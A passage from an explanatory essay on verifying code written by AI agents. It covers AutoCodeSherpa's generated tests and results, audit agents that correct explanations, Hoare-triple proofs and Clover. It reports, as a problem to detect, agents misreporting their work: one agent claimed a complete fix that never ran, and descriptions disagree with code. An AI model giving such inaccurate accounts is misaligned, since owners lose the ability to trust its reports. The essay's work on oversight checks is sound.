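2. **It wrote a test.** For any whole number `x` within a certain range, the test checks whether `f(g(x))` comes out as a number.
3. **It narrowed the test.** The tool ran the test on the faulty program. If an input failed for an unrelated reason, the tool rewrote the test, and if an input didn't trigger the bug, the tool excluded it.
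4. **It looked inside the program.** The tool found the responsible function and proposed a condition for a specific line: the bug occurs when the argument of a function is itself a function. It keeps such a condition only if the condition is true for inputs that trigger the bug and false for the others it tries.

The last condition shows a maintainer what to repair. The faulty line couldn't handle a function as an argument, which triggered error-handling code that should never have run. The maintainer can also apply a proposed fix and run the test again. If `f(g(x))` still doesn't evaluate to a number, the fix has failed, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

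Using GPT-5-mini, AutoCodeSherpa produced a test for 433 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The input and output conditions were both correct in 318 of those tests. Model use cost about a dollar per bug in the two projects for which Kang and colleagues report costs.

They then used the tests to judge 396 fixes by another agent, of which 151 were correct and 245 were wrong. AutoCodeSherpa rejected 105 of the wrong fixes, more than twice as many as the best alternative, but it also rejected 19 of the correct ones. Its rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. Of the fixes it rejected, 85% were wrong, but only 49% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 38% of all the fixes.

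The 140 wrong fixes that passed show where the method is weak. In 53 cases, the test checked only that an error message had gone away, and in 51 the bug report hadn't fully described the correct behaviour. The remaining 36 fixes solved the reported problem, but the project's developers had changed more than the report asked for. It seems harsh to count those against the test. If they count as correct, about 62% of the accepted fixes were right.

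Pan and colleagues' audit agent uses extra tests to correct explanations that other agents have written, and it improved the explanations of all five agents in ExplainBench. The approach suits errors like Lingxi's, where the agent claimed a complete fix but the method it had changed never ran. Running the program on the original bug would show that the patch had no effect.

An audit can correct the explanation without fixing the patch. It might replace "Orders over 100 now get the discount" with "Orders of exactly 100 also get the discount", but the owner would still have to ask for another edit to change the code. The auditor also has to choose what to test and describe the results, so the revised explanation can still be wrong about anything the auditor didn't test.

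### Proving that code meets a specification

A test tries particular inputs and can miss the one that matters, while a proof covers every input. For example, if an order can be any whole amount up to a million, a test that tries 100 amounts purely at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including an order of exactly 100.

The usual way to state what a proof should show is a Hoare triple, which Kang and colleagues also use to define their conditions. It has three parts: what is true before the code runs, the code, and what must be true afterwards. For the shop, it could be:

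    {total is a whole number}
    the discount code
    {the discount applies if total > 100, and not otherwise}

The triple holds if the last statement is true whenever the first statement is true and the code finishes. The first and last statements form the *specification*. The agent's code applies the discount if `total >= 100`, so a proof would have to show that `total >= 100` and `total > 100` always agree. They disagree when the total is exactly 100, so no valid proof exists. Changing `>=` to `>` in the code makes the two conditions identical and the proof trivial.

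The owner wouldn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a separate program can check each step and will reject a faulty proof, however convincing the accompanying text. The owner can therefore let a model write both the code and the proof.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) combines proof with the kind of rebuilding used in HumanEvalExplain to check whether a program, its English description and its formal specification agree. A proof tool checks that the program meets its specification. A language model also tries to recreate each of the three from the others, and the method compares the new versions with the originals. On small textbook programs, it accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately incorrect ones.

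Clover could catch the shop's agent describing the rule as "over 100" while writing `>=`. It would miss the aligned failure, where the agent misreads the request and writes "at least 100" in the program, the description and the specification. All three would agree, and the proof would show only that the program meets the wrong specification.

Proofs have usually taken too much work to be practical for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Models that can write proofs could reduce this work, but a proof would still cover only what its specification states.

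A specification may cover only a security property, such as the absence of memory errors. A proof that no input can crash a program with a memory error is much stronger than a report that the tests passed, but it doesn't show that the program's results are correct. The shop's `>=` would not cause a memory error, so code with the faulty discount could still meet this specification.

Security properties are also easier to specify than the shop's discount rule. Nobody wants memory errors, so much the same specification can rule them out in many programs. No standard specification covers who should get the shop's discount, so someone has to write that rule. If the agent writes it, someone else has to check it against the original request.

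A proof is usually about the source code, so it doesn't protect against a corrupt compiler like Thompson's. A proof also can't check a claim like "The policy is unchanged" about the returns page, because the claim has no exact meaning for a computer to test. For claims like that, the owner still needs both versions of the page and a person who knows the policy.

Checking the specification is easier than checking the program, but people still make mistakes. Programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study misjudged about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. A specification can also be true but nearly useless. "The discount is never negative" would hold for the agent's code, and a computer could prove it, but it doesn't mention who gets the discount. The owner can guard against both problems by trying the specification on particular orders before anyone attempts a proof. It should rule out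 the discount at 99 and 100 and require it at 101. A specification that allows the discount at 100 is wrong or incomplete, even if the code satisfies it.
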